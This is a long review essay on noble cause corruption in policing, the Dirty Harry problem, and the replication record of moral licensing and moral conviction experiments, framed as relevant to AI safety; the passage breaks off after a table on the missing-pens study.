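# Noble Cause Corruption and Moral Licensing: How Belief in a Good Cause Leads to Wrongdoing, and What It Implies for AI Safety

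## What noble cause corruption means

Noble cause corruption means breaking laws or basic rules for an end the wrongdoer believes is good, rather than for personal gain. The usual examples come from policing. Suppose a detective is sure she knows who committed a murder, but the only witness has backed out and nobody has found the weapon. She puts a pistol under the seat of the suspect's car, pretends to find it during a search and swears in court that it was his. *Literature review* (Newburn, 2015), a survey of police corruption for the British police inspectorate, lists planting evidence, known in police slang as "flaking", alongside kickbacks, theft from arrested people and the protection of illegal businesses. Unlike officers who do those other things, the detective takes nothing for herself and thinks she is doing right.

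The definition can also apply outside the police. Isabel de Bruin Cardoso of the Rotterdam School of Management has urged the supervisory boards of charities to watch how highly a charity thinks of itself and its work. The idea is also relevant to people trying to prevent artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, because few goals seem larger or more urgent.

### The Dirty Harry problem

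Carl Klockars gave the classic account in *The Dirty Harry Problem* (1980). The name comes from the film *Dirty Harry*, in which a San Francisco detective uses more and more illegal methods to try to save an abducted young woman, and fails. An officer faces a Dirty Harry problem when the end is unquestionably good and urgent, and only dirty means will achieve it.

Klockars held that an officer in this position will be guilty of something whatever she does. She can use the dirty means, use a means that is not dirty enough to work, or walk away, and so be guilty of abusing a suspect, say, or of leaving a victim to die. He thought that redefining what the police are for, or justifying the means, could not remove the problem. The danger is that an officer will believe she has found a way out, because officers who believe this lose their sense of moral proportion. Some stop caring or turn cynical,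 and others care so much that they use dirty means too readily and too crudely.

Klockars concluded that the only safeguard is to punish officers who use dirty means, and agencies that endorse those means, even when the end was good. One reason to punish someone who had no innocent option is that an officer who expects to lose her job for planting a gun will plant one, if ever, only when she thinks the end is worth her career.

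That argument works only if punishment deters, and Newburn, who repeats Klockars's conclusion, also writes that the evidence that punishing individual corrupt officers has a deterrent effect is not strong. *Punishing 'Dirty Hands'* (De Wijze, 2013) describes strong disagreement over punishment even among philosophers who accept that such dilemmas exist, because the standard justifications for punishment do not fit a person who did wrong in order to do right. Klockars saw that anyone who follows his advice faces a Dirty Harry problem too, since they must harm an officer who acted for a compelling end.

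The planted pistol probably doesn't meet Klockars's conditions. Convicting this suspect is a good end only if he is the murderer. The detective believes he is, but the trial is supposed to test that belief, and she has rigged it. She also doesn't know that clean means would have failed, since another month's work might have turned up a second witness. Klockars's conditions describe the officer's actual situation, while the definition of noble cause corruption refers only to what she believes about it. An officer can therefore commit noble cause corruption without facing a Dirty Harry problem, and she will have trouble noticing this if she feels certain and hurried.

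People disagree about whether such an act can ever be right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of corruption, the typical wrongdoer acts for what she believes is right, but she is mistaken or self-deceived. The account allows exceptions. For example, if a man bribes an immigration official so that a friend can enter Australia for life-saving treatment, the bribe may be justified, all things considered, even though it corrupts the official. The encyclopedia's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* describes a related position, that averting a catastrophe can require evil acts and that those acts should still be called evil.

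### The term and its critics

The problem is older than the term "noble cause corruption". Kleinig (2002), in *Rethinking Noble Cause Corruption*, traced the term's emergence over the previous fourteen years, which points to the late 1980s. Edwin Delattre, a philosopher who worked extensively with police departments, published *Character and Cops* in 1989. In its sixth edition, he defined noble cause corruption as breaking fundamental laws, without personal gain, for a purpose that appeals to basic moral feeling. Delattre (1991), in *Against Brutality and Corruption*, complained that a television report had left viewers thinking that corruption normally starts with temptation and greed. He wrote that it frequently starts when officers use excessive force on people they think are guilty, sometimes from "a misguided sense of justice".

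Unlike Klockars, Delattre thought the remedy was good character. He called sanctions and changes in the working environment "poor substitutes for personal character". Caplan (1990) quoted this line in a review of the book, *The Ethics of the "Unprofessional Profession"*, and doubted that the remedy would work. He argued that where officers believe nothing around them is honest, only a few will still show excellent character. He added that drug and gambling squads probably cannot succeed without cutting legal corners, which they then cannot explain to outsiders.

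Crank and Caldero's *Police Ethics* (2000), which did much to spread the term, describes corruption "committed in the name of good ends". In the fourth edition, Caldero, Dailey and Withrow (2018) describe the noble cause as a commitment to "doing something about bad people". Their examples of corruption include "testilying", or lying under oath to get a dangerous person off the street, and posing as a member of the public to phone in a tip that gives police grounds for a raid. They argue that officers already have this commitment when they join and that departments hire for it. If so, departments select for a trait that puts officers at risk of noble cause corruption, and recruiting people of good character will not remove that risk.

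These definitions agree in outline, but researchers have found them hard to use, and scholars disagree about whether the conduct is corruption at all. Sanja Kutnjak Ivković, a leading writer on the police, reserves that word for acts that officers commit largely for personal gain. Newburn rejects this restriction because the causes and remedies of the two kinds of misconduct overlap so much in practice, and he prefers a definition that includes advantage to the department. But advantage to a department is not a noble cause either, since an officer who fakes evidence to meet an arrest target may improve only the department's figures.

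The noble cause has also been hard to measure. Crank, Flaherty and Giacomazzi (2007), in *The noble cause*, asked deputies in a sheriff's office in the western United States twelve questions about it. The answers fell into three separate factors, so the questions measured at least three attitudes rather than one.

*Noble Cause Corruption Revisited* (van Halderen and Kolthoff, 2017) found surprisingly little progress after more than thirty years of research on the concept. It blamed the lack of a clear common definition and the difficulty of making the concept measurable. The paper proposed replacing the term with "task-related rule-breaking", in which a police officer breaks a law or a formal internal rule in support of a lawful task. It compared this new concept with 55 related ones from other fields and found the closest links with organizational crime, state crime and unethical pro-organizational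 behavior, which is misconduct by staff that is meant to benefit their organization. Van Halderen's doctoral thesis, *Taakgerelateerd ongeoorloofd handelen* (2019), then used the new term in a study of the Dutch police.

The new term is easier to apply because a researcher doesn't have to establish what an officer believed. She only has to identify a rule, a breach of it and the lawful task the breach supported. But the definition leaves out belief in a good end. A tired officer who skips a required form to finish an arrest sooner has broken a rule in support of his task, even if he had no noble cause in mind. Anyone who wants to know whether belief in a cause leads to wrongdoing still has to find out what the wrongdoer believed.

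### Four ways to reach the same act

Psychologists have described several processes that could lead from a good cause to a planted pistol. Each would leave different signs.

Moral licensing is the claimed effect in which doing good makes a person more likely to do wrong afterwards, as if the good deed had earned some credit. The opposite pattern, in which good conduct makes further good conduct more likely, is called moral consistency. Suppose the detective had reported a thieving colleague the month before, even though it made things harder for her, and now feels entitled to one lapse. The earlier good deed is the sign of moral licensing. It need not be connected to the murder, and the lapse could equally be a padded overtime claim.

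A person holds an attitude with moral conviction when she sees it as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or convention. A detective with this kind of conviction thinks it wrong for a killer to walk free, whatever the rules of evidence require. She might break those rules to convict a suspect, but she would not claim overtime she hadn't worked, because that wouldn't serve her cause. Her rule-breaking should stop if she comes to think the suspect is innocent.

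Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people reframe harmful conduct so that it no longer troubles their conscience. One way, moral justification, is to present the harmful act as serving a higher purpose. In this case, the detective knows that planting evidence is wrong but tells herself that the gun only fills a gap in the file and that a murderer has no claim to a fair trial. Such language is a sign of moral disengagement only if she uses it before the act. Her scruples might return if a colleague made her describe plainly what she was about to do. Loyens (2014), in *Rule bending by morally disengaged detectives*, looked for this kind of reasoning by observing and interviewing officers in two European police agencies.

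Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already been put in. The detective has spent a year on the theory that this man is the killer, and the evidence no longer supports it. Dropping the theory would mean admitting that the year was wasted, so she plants a pistol to support it. If escalation is the cause, a second detective who took over the file last week, with the same evidence and the same opinion of the suspect, would not plant the pistol, because he has no year of work to justify.

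More than one of these can affect the same person, but they call for different remedies. Having someone new review the file helps against escalation but does little about conviction, which the new reviewer may share.

### Motive, removed inhibition or pretext

A more basic question about any such case is how much the good cause contributed to the wrongdoing. Suppose the detective will be promoted if the suspect goes to prison. The cause may have been her motive, in which case she would have planted the gun even without the prospect of promotion. It may have removed an inhibition, in which case she wanted the promotion and would not have framed someone just for that, but was willing to frame a killer. Or it may have been a pretext, in which case she would have framed anybody for the promotion and mentions justice because it sounds better.

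The readings predict different behavior once the cause and the private gain come apart.

| Reading | Good cause, no private gain | Good cause and private gain | Private gain, no good cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Removed inhibition | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule |
| Pretext | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule | Breaks the rule |

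When a good cause and a private gain are both present, every reading predicts the same act. Real scandals often involve both. Detectives who solve murders win promotions, and founders who believe in their companies also own shares in them. A court record showing that the accused talked about a mission and also benefited from it is therefore consistent with every reading.

Strictly, only the first reading is noble cause corruption as defined above. The pretext reading is ordinary corruption with a moral excuse. The boundary between them is blurred. Gill, in *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a review drawing on 254 publications, counts rule-breaking as pro-social when its end goal is another person's welfare and any reward to the rule-breaker is secondary. The test is sensible, but nobody can observe an end goal directly, and Gill adds that people classify the same act differently depending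 on their own beliefs and interests.

The best evidence from real cases comes from moments when the cause and the career pointed in different directions. For example, the detective might learn that another man fired the shot, when the conviction would still earn her the promotion. Whether she then owns up about the pistol helps show which motive she acted on. Notes and messages from before the act are much stronger evidence than a speech to the jury, because a person who needs an excuse has every reason to find a noble one. Who bore the risk also matters, since the cause is less likely to be a pretext if she broke the rule at her own risk.

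An officer's motive can change over time. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Police corruption* describes an unwritten code among officers that a "real villain" deserves to be set up. Officers can justify this as a noble cause, but the accompanying disillusionment with the courts can easily turn into corruption for profit. An officer who first planted a gun for the sake of justice might later do it for money and still say she did it for justice.

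### Effect size and publication bias

Experimenters can create the situations that real cases seldom supply. They can offer a good cause without private gain to some people, private gain without a good cause to others, and count how many cheat. They usually report the result as an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread):

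d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

The measure g is nearly the same as d, with a correction for small samples. Suppose people who cheat for a charity overstate their test scores by 3 points on average, people who cheat for themselves overstate theirs by 2, and the standard deviation is 5. Then d is 0.2, which is a small difference. If the overstatements follow a bell curve, a person picked at random from the charity group has about a 56% chance of having overstated more than a person picked at random from the other group, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

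Publication bias is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null ones, and it inflates the average published effect. An experiment with 20 people in each group needs an effect size (d) of about 0.64 or more to pass the usual test of statistical significance, which chance alone would pass one time in twenty. If the true effect is 0.2 and journals print only significant results in the expected direction, every published estimate will be at least three times too large. Averaging fifty such papers won't remove this bias, so a single large study that its authors promised to publish whatever the result can give a better estimate than all fifty.

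## Moral licensing experiments and their replications

Psychologists have published hundreds of papers on moral licensing and related effects. The early experiments were mostly small, and the estimated effect has shrunk as researchers have run larger studies.

### The founding experiments

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, ran the experiments that started research on moral licensing. In one of them, 132 Princeton students chose among five applicants for a starting job at a consulting firm. One applicant was the best, with the highest grades and an economics degree from a prestigious institution. Some students saw a photograph showing this applicant as a white woman or a Black man, while the rest saw a white man. The other four applicants were always white men. Most students chose the best applicant, and those who chose a woman or a Black man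 could then feel that they had shown they weren't prejudiced.

For the second decision, some students imagined running a cement company that needed someone to bargain with foremen on building sites. Others imagined being the police chief of a small, all-white town where the last Black officer had quit over hostile treatment. The students rated whether the job suited one sex or one race better on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored a man or a white person. Students who had seen the woman or Black man as the star averaged 4.8, while the others averaged 4.4.

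In another experiment, students first judged five sexist statements right or wrong. One group read claims about "most women", such as that most are not really smart. Another group read the same claims about "some women", which are harder to reject. Men in the "most women" group then leaned further toward a man for the cement job than men in the "some women" group (5.1 against 4.4). Women showed no difference. Monin and Miller also had 39 men rate how ambiguous the statements were, without judging them, and these men showed no effect. This suggests that the effect came from rejecting the statements rather than just reading them.

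Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, measured donations rather than opinions. They told people that the study was about handwriting. Each person copied out nine words and used them in a short story about themselves. The words were good traits such as "fair" and "kind", bad traits such as "selfish", or neutral words such as "book" and "keys". Later the experimenters asked everyone for a donation to charity. People who had written about their good traits gave one fifth as much as people who had written about their bad ones. In a further experiment, people played a factory manager who had agreed with other manufacturers to run costly pollution filters 60% of the time. They then said how often they would really run the filters.

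The "one fifth" figure overstates the case for licensing, because people who have just called themselves selfish may give extra to make up for it, which psychologists call moral cleansing. The fair comparison is with the group that used neutral words. Against that group, the effect sizes were 0.62 for donations and 0.59 for the filters. But each group had only 14 to 17 people, and the 95% confidence intervals (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) ran from about −0.1 to 1.3, which includes zero.

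The experiment closest to real wrongdoing is in *Do green products make us better people?* (Mazar and Zhong, 2010). Participants chose products from a selection that was either mostly green, with items such as energy-saving light bulbs, or mostly conventional. They then did a task in which they could win money by knowingly giving wrong answers, and afterward paid themselves. Those who had chosen from the green selection gave more false answers and took more money than they had won. People who only looked at green products became more generous, if anything, so Mazar and Zhong attributed the cheating to the purchase.

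### Credits and credentials

Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral Self-Licensing*, distinguish two explanations of why a good deed might lead to a bad one. On the credits account, good deeds work like deposits in a bank. The wrongdoer knows the act is wrong but feels she has earned the right to do it. On the credentials account, her good record changes how she sees the act, so that it no longer seems wrong to her.

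In theory, someone who is using up moral credits would condemn the act as much as anyone else, feel worse about herself afterwards and eventually run out of credits. Someone with moral credentials would view the act more favorably, feel no worse about herself and be able to repeat it indefinitely, as long as each repetition had an innocent explanation. The detective from the previous section who reports a thieving colleague and then pads her overtime claim is using up credits. She is relying on credentials if, after a long record of treating Black suspects fairly, she stops a Black driver on thin evidence without worrying that she might be biased.

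Neither moral credentials nor moral credits explain the planted pistol well. Credentials work only when the later act is ambiguous. Monin and Miller thought that if their second question had been more clearly about prejudice, the earlier choice might have held students to their principles instead of freeing them to act against them. Planting a gun has no innocent explanation. Credits could offset an act that is plainly wrong, but a detective would need to have done a great deal of good to offset framing someone, and even more to do it regularly.

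Monin and Miller also held that credentials make people more comfortable acting, but not more motivated to act. In the terms used earlier, a license removes an inhibition but doesn't supply the motive.

People may even establish moral credentials on purpose. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that people who expected to turn down a Black job applicant first tried to show that they weren't racist. So a good deed that comes shortly before a bad one may be preparation for it rather than its cause.

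### What happened to the average

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at d = 0.31. At that size, a random person from the licensed group has about a 59% chance of behaving worse than a random person from the control group.

These studies were too small to provide strong support for moral licensing. They averaged about 81 participants. If each had two groups of about 40 and the true effect was 0.31, only a little over one in four would reach statistical significance, so the literature should contain many null results. Blanken and colleagues found that published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones, which is what publication bias would produce.

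Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for that bias. They started from a meta-analysis by Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, which had put the effect at 0.32, but first had to fix errors in the data. Mazar and Zhong had labeled standard errors as standard deviations, so the meta-analysis had recorded an effect of about 0.5 as more than 3. After Kuper and Bott fixed this and other problems, the average effect was 0.27.

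Kuper and Bott then applied two corrections. One, called PET-PEESE, fits a line through the results:

effect size = b₀ + b₁ × standard error

Small studies have large standard errors. If they get published only when they find large effects, effect sizes will rise with the standard error and b₁ will be positive. The intercept, b₀, then estimates what a study with no sampling error would find. If b₀ differs significantly from zero, the method refits the line using the square of the standard error. The method gave an estimate of −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The other correction, a selection model, estimates the average effect, how much effects vary between studies, and how likely a nonsignificant result is to be published. It gave an average effect of 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought that −0.05 might be too low and 0.18 too high.

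Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, pointed out a problem besides publication bias. The earlier meta-analyses had included a study only if its authors predicted licensing, which left out most of the evidence for moral consistency. For example, in "foot-in-the-door" experiments, people who agree to a small favor become more likely to agree to a bigger one. Foss and Dempsey found in 1979 that people who had helped promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. As in a licensing experiment, people did a good deed and then had a chance to do another, but the result was the opposite.

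Ferguson and colleagues analyzed 217 effects from 31,242 participants, regardless of what the original researchers had predicted. Foot-in-the-door studies with charitable or helpful requests showed consistency (g = −0.44, where a minus sign means that good deeds led to more good deeds). Licensing appeared reliably only when experimenters measured bad behavior, such as cheating, rather than a reduction in good behavior, such as smaller donations. The effect in those studies of bad behavior was 0.25. This result gives the strongest support to the idea that licensing helps to explain corruption, because corruption is also bad behavior.

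No existing theory readily explains why writing about one's good traits produced licensing in Sachdeva's experiment, the opposite effect (consistency) in one by Aquino and colleagues the same year, and no effect in later replications.

### Repeating the experiments

Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014), in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, ran those replications with Sachdeva's own materials. They tested 105 students on donations and 150 on the pollution filters in a Dutch university laboratory, then 940 Americans online on both. In all three studies, people who wrote about their good traits behaved no differently from people who wrote with neutral words. Blanken and colleagues averaged their results with Sachdeva's original ones and found an effect of 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35.

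In the donation study, 56% of participants ignored the instructions, either by not writing about themselves or by using the words negatively ("I am neither a very caring nor compassionate individual"). Excluding them didn't change the result. The laboratory studies are weaker evidence than they look, because the donation study compared good-trait and neutral words in only 71 people, which gave it about a 73% chance of detecting an effect as large as Sachdeva's. The online study was big enough to detect a much smaller effect.

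Kuper and Bott report that Urban, Bahník and Kohlová repeated Mazar and Zhong's work on green shopping with 1,274 participants and found no moral licensing.

Monin and Miller's result has held up best, though not very well. Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories ran the same set of experiments, found an effect in the expected direction among 3,134 people, but its size was 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the consulting-firm experiment online with 932 Americans. Their study was a registered report, so reviewers assessed the plan before anyone collected data. The effect was close to zero in the scenario about race (0.02 to 0.08, depending on whom they excluded). In the scenario about gender it was between −0.38 and −0.50, so people who had been able to choose a woman favored men less afterwards.

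In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues randomly chose which experiments to replicate, which addresses the possible objection that replicators pick on famous or implausible results. They collected 224 articles connected with the literature, narrowed them down to about 110 experiments that could run online, and drew from those for doctoral students to repeat. A second student checked each replication, the students registered their methods in advance, and each sample was 2.5 times the size of the original. The team presented the results in October 2024 and doesn't seem to have published them as a paper since.

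| Result | Original findings | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No effect | 24% | 72% |

Of the 25 findings, two (8%) showed licensing, and one of those was only marginally significant. If neither licensing nor consistency existed, chance alone would produce about 0.6 significant results in each direction. One clear case of licensing is roughly what chance would give, but five cases of consistency are harder to explain that way.

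Both licensing results concerned misconduct, one of them dishonest reporting of income. All five consistency results concerned charity or the environment. This agrees with Ferguson and colleagues' finding that licensing shows up as bad behavior rather than as a lack of good behavior, although two results are very little evidence.

### Whether anyone is watching

The best current defense of moral licensing is that it depends on being observed by other people, and that replicators removed this condition. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* that licensing is about reputation. Once other people have seen you behave well, you can behave slightly worse in front of them without much harm to your reputation. Anonymous participants have no reputation to draw on, so online experiments should find no effect.

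In a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, the moral licensing effect was 0.65 when participants knew that others would see their responses and 0.13 when nobody was watching. After correction for publication bias, these effects fell to 0.51 and about zero, respectively.

This is a sensible idea, but the evidence for it is thin. The figure for watched participants comes from 11 effects and 546 people, and after correction its interval runs from 0.00 to 0.79. Nobody randomly assigned experiments to have an observer, so the watched experiments may differ from the others in other ways. The audit by Donnelly and colleagues used only online studies, so reputation could explain why it found so little. But the audit had picked designs that didn't need an observer in the room, and most of the original findings had still shown licensing. If licensing requires an audience, those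 positive results are hard to explain except by chance and selective publication.

The one direct test suggests otherwise. In Monin and Miller's third experiment, some students chose the Black applicant for one experimenter and then answered the police question for a second, who supposedly knew nothing about the first choice. These students favored a white officer about as much as students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.8 and 4.9, against 4.2 for students without credentials). Monin and Miller concluded that credentials partly reassure people about themselves. But the experiment had 30 participants in three groups, far too few to settle the question.

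Rotella and colleagues also checked whether licensing is stronger when the second act is ambiguous, as the credentials account predicts, and found no difference. This is only weak evidence against that account, because their coders had to judge ambiguity from descriptions of the experiments.

Bigger experiments could settle much of this. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is really there. For two equal groups and the usual significance test, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

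n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

| True effect | Origin of the figure | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Rotella and colleagues, watched, uncorrected | 37 |
| 0.31 | Blanken and colleagues | 163 |
| 0.18 | Kuper and Bott, selection model | 485 |
| 0.15 | Many Labs 3 | 698 |
| 0.13 | Rotella and colleagues, unwatched, uncorrected | 930 |

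Sachdeva's groups had at most 17 people each. The audit's samples were 2.5 times the size of a typical licensing study's, but that is still only about 100 people per group, too few to rule out an effect of 0.13. Its null results are therefore good evidence against effects as large as the original papers reported, but not against a tiny one. A well-run test of licensing in front of an audience would need relatively few participants, as the first row of the table shows.

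Even if that test succeeded, it would do little to explain secret wrongdoing. If Rotella and colleagues are right, a good reputation makes observers more forgiving about what they see next. The detective who plants a pistol makes sure that nobody sees her do it, and the jury can't excuse an act it doesn't know about because of her reputation for honesty. That reputation may make the jury more likely to believe her testimony, but this doesn't explain why she feels free to lie.

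The argument is weaker when the wrongdoing is secret only from outsiders. A detective might plant the pistol in front of a partner who has watched her work honestly for ten years and will give her the benefit of the doubt, so reputation-based licensing could operate. None of the experiments above examined a group that hides its conduct from outsiders.

### The missing cause

A more serious limitation is that none of these experiments gave people a cause that their wrongdoing would serve. Mazar and Zhong's shoppers did something mildly good for the environment and then cheated to get money for themselves, which did nothing for the environment. Sachdeva's participants wrote about being kind, and the experimenters then measured how much they gave away. In both cases the good part was over before the bad part began. The detective, by contrast, thinks that planting the pistol is itself the good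 deed, or at least the only way to complete it.

Even a large licensing effect would mainly show that people who have done good sometimes take a little for themselves afterwards, which is closer to ordinary corruption than to noble cause corruption. Likewise, the failed replications don't show that belief in a cause is harmless.

Some experiments are a little closer to noble cause corruption because the good deed in them hasn't happened yet. Khan and Dhar found that people who imagined agreeing to help another student for a few hours then gave less to charity, according to Merritt and colleagues. Donnelly and colleagues list a 2014 experiment by Cojoc and Stoian in which people who expected to give to charity later cheated more. Someone who believes her work will save many lives always has future good deeds to think about. But these experiments come from the same literature that replicated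 badly, and giving less to charity isn't necessary for helping a student.

The evidence for consistency isn't entirely reassuring either. In their review, *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Mullen and Monin (2015) concluded that people tend toward consistency when they think abstractly about how their conduct reflects their values, and toward licensing when they think concretely about what they have done. People devoted to a cause presumably think about their values a great deal, so they should be consistent. Consistency leads people to give blood at a blood drive, but it might also lead a detective who cares most about sending killers to prison to plant the gun. Testing this would require letting people break a rule for something they believe in, as experiments on dishonesty that benefits others do.

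## Experiments on moral conviction and dishonesty for a good cause

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her collaborators measure how much people see a cause as a matter of right and wrong, but they mostly ask them to judge what others did for it. Researchers who study cheating let people lie for someone else's benefit, but seldom ask whether the liar cares about whoever gains. The detective with the pistol both believes in her cause and breaks the rule herself, a combination that neither kind of experiment tests.

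### How researchers measure moral conviction

Skitka measures moral conviction by asking people about it directly. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual questions. Participants are asked how much their feelings about an issue, such as abortion, are connected to their core moral beliefs and how much they rest on fundamental questions of right and wrong. They answer on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The researcher doesn't decide beforehand which issues count as moral, since one supporter of legal abortion may think banning it is wrong, while another may simply want to have the option.

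A strong attitude is one that a person holds with certainty, thinks important or takes to an extreme. Someone can be certain that her city needs a tram line, and care a lot about it, without thinking that people who prefer buses are doing wrong. Skitka argues that moral conviction is more than attitude strength. Across 21 political issues, people with more conviction were more likely to see their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid in every time and culture (0.44). A correlation of 0.50 means that one measure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Conviction still predicted both beliefs after the researchers adjusted for attitude strength.

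People with more conviction about an issue also report feeling less choice in decisions about it, as one would expect if conviction supplies a motive and doesn't just remove an inhibition. In bargaining games that stood in for political compromises, they took more aggressive positions against opponents they thought disagreed with them, though aggressive bargaining doesn't break any rules.

### Judging a procedure by its result

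People usually accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. Skitka's best-known claim is that a fair process no longer has this effect when they have a moral conviction about the answer. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2016), in *Morality and Justice*, explain that such people don't need to ask whether a court is generally trustworthy, because they can check whether it got this case right, and if it didn't, they conclude that something is wrong with the court.

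Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, tested the claim with a case very close to noble cause corruption. They gave 136 students a newspaper report about the murder of a young couple during a burglary. In half the versions, the detective lied to a magistrate to get a search warrant, saying his informer had a long record of reliability. In the other half, he told the truth, and the trial judge later excluded the evidence. Each version also showed that the defendant was guilty (he had bragged to friends about the crime), that he was innocent (someone else had bragged), or that people who knew the case disagreed. The jury then either convicted or acquitted him.

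When students knew whether the defendant was guilty, the detective's lie had no detectable effect on how fair they thought the verdict was. Their ratings depended instead on whether the verdict matched the facts, which explained 41% of the variation. The lie seemed to affect ratings only when guilt was unclear, and that effect just missed statistical significance.

But the students still cared about the lie. When Skitka and Houston asked how fair the investigation and trial had been, they rated the honest version 0.29 on average and the dishonest one −1.29, where negative numbers mean unfair. A person can care about due process and still hold roughly Klockars's position, that the murderer deserved his conviction and the detective deserves to lose his job.

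A second experiment, with 123 students in six groups, used a more extreme violation. Either a court convicted the defendant and the state executed him, or the father of one victim shot him dead outside the courthouse before the trial. When guilt was unclear, students thought the death fairer after a trial (0.35, on a scale from −4 to 4) than after the shooting (−1.29). The difference was not significant when they knew that he was guilty or knew that he was innocent. Skitka and Houston concluded that the guilty man's death seemed equally fair whether he was executed or shot by the father.

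The data don't support "equally". Each group had only about 20 students, too few to distinguish a moderate difference from none. The test statistic for the guilty man implies a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations between the trial and the shooting, compared with about 0.75 when guilt was unclear. Students also rated the trial as the fairer procedure overall, with no sign that this gap depended on whether the man was guilty.

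The students also learned from the newspaper who did it, whereas the detective has only her own belief.

Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen (2002) studied the question outside the laboratory, in the case of Elián González, a five-year-old whose mother drowned while trying to reach Florida from Cuba by boat. His relatives in Miami and his father in Cuba fought over custody until federal officials seized him in a dawn raid. Skitka and Mullen surveyed a random national sample several weeks before the raid, then surveyed people again after the raid and after the boy went home. Moral conviction about how the case should end was the best predictor of whether people later thought the process was fair and accepted the decision. People's views before the raid of how fairly the government was acting did not significantly improve the prediction.

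The first survey came before the raid, so anger about the raid can't have produced the convictions. Something else, such as political loyalties, might still explain both the convictions and the later judgments. Napier and Tyler disputed whether conviction overrides procedural fairness. Skitka and Mullen replied in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008), standing by their analysis but accepting that earlier views of a procedure sometimes predict later views of it, even among people with moral convictions about the result.

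Reactions to a Supreme Court ruling on assisted suicide fit the same pattern. In *Moral Combat*, an episode of the psychology podcast Hidden Brain, Skitka explains that people with strong convictions found the court more trustworthy after it agreed with them and less legitimate after it didn't. Researchers later found similar results for its ruling on same-sex marriage.

These findings are more relevant to how other people respond when they learn that a detective has planted a pistol than to why she planted it. Klockars's safeguard depends on somebody being willing to punish her. Her colleagues may not be willing if they know that the suspect was a killer and judge the case by its result.

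### Excusing lies and violence

UIC Today's *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views* describes an experiment on this kind of leniency by Allison Mueller and Skitka, published in print in 2018. People read a political monologue, which they believed had aired on public radio, about federal funding for Planned Parenthood. Mueller and Skitka then told each person, at random, that the monologue was either true or false. Participants rated how justified the speaker had been in delivering it, then reported their own position on the issue and their moral conviction about it.

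Everyone valued honesty, but people were more accepting of a lie that served a goal they shared and held with moral conviction. They also condemned advocacy for the other side more than advocacy for their own, whether it was true or false, so some of the leniency toward liars may just be approval of anyone who argues for their side. People reported their convictions only after learning whether the speaker had lied, which could have changed their answers, because someone who has just excused a lie has a reason to call the issue deeply moral.

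It is less clear how far this tolerance extends. Skitka and colleagues write that people tolerate "nearly any means, including lying and violence" in pursuit of morally preferred ends. But when the Planned Parenthood results came out, Skitka said that people are not comfortable excusing heinous crimes for a moral end, though they are comparatively tolerant of violations such as lying. The second statement fits the evidence better, because the killing that students excused most readily was a highly sympathetic case of vigilantism, in which a father shot a man who the students knew had murdered his son.

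In *The Social and Political Implications of Moral Conviction*, Skitka reports that moral conviction is associated with greater acceptance of violent solutions to conflict, and suggests that conviction can help motivate violent protest and terrorism. Accepting violence in a survey is very different from committing it. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) also showed, in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier survey estimates of this support.

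People with strong moral convictions usually act lawfully. A meta-analysis covering 39,085 cases found that they were more likely to vote and to take part in activism, and that this was equally true on the left and the right. Hungarians with stronger convictions about the refugee crisis were more likely to work in shelters and collect donations. Even if nearly every political terrorist has strong moral convictions, so do millions of people who write to their representatives, so conviction alone is of very little use in distinguishing the two groups.

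Pauls (2022) notes that researchers have often assumed, without testing it, that seeing someone violate a moral conviction moves people to act.

### The missing pens

Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, studied people's own behavior. A week before the experiment, they asked students for their views on abortion. In the experiment, the students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late-term abortion, with a verdict of guilty or not guilty chosen at random. At the end, the experimenters asked everyone to put their pens in a box. They had numbered the pens in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they could tell who had kept one.

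Among students with a moral conviction that abortion should be legal, 25% took the pen after a guilty verdict and none did after an acquittal. Among students without a conviction either way, 4% took it after a guilty verdict and 15% after an acquittal. Mullen and Nadler concluded that people become more willing to break unrelated rules when an outcome offends their moral convictions. They suggested that people who think an authority decided wrongly may care less about following rules in general.

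The percentages look impressive until one works out how many pens they represent. The reported test statistics imply these numbers:

| Students | Pens taken after guilty verdict | Pens taken after acquittal |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice moral conviction | 3 of 12 | 0 of 28 |
| No moral conviction | 1 of 28 | 7 of 47 |

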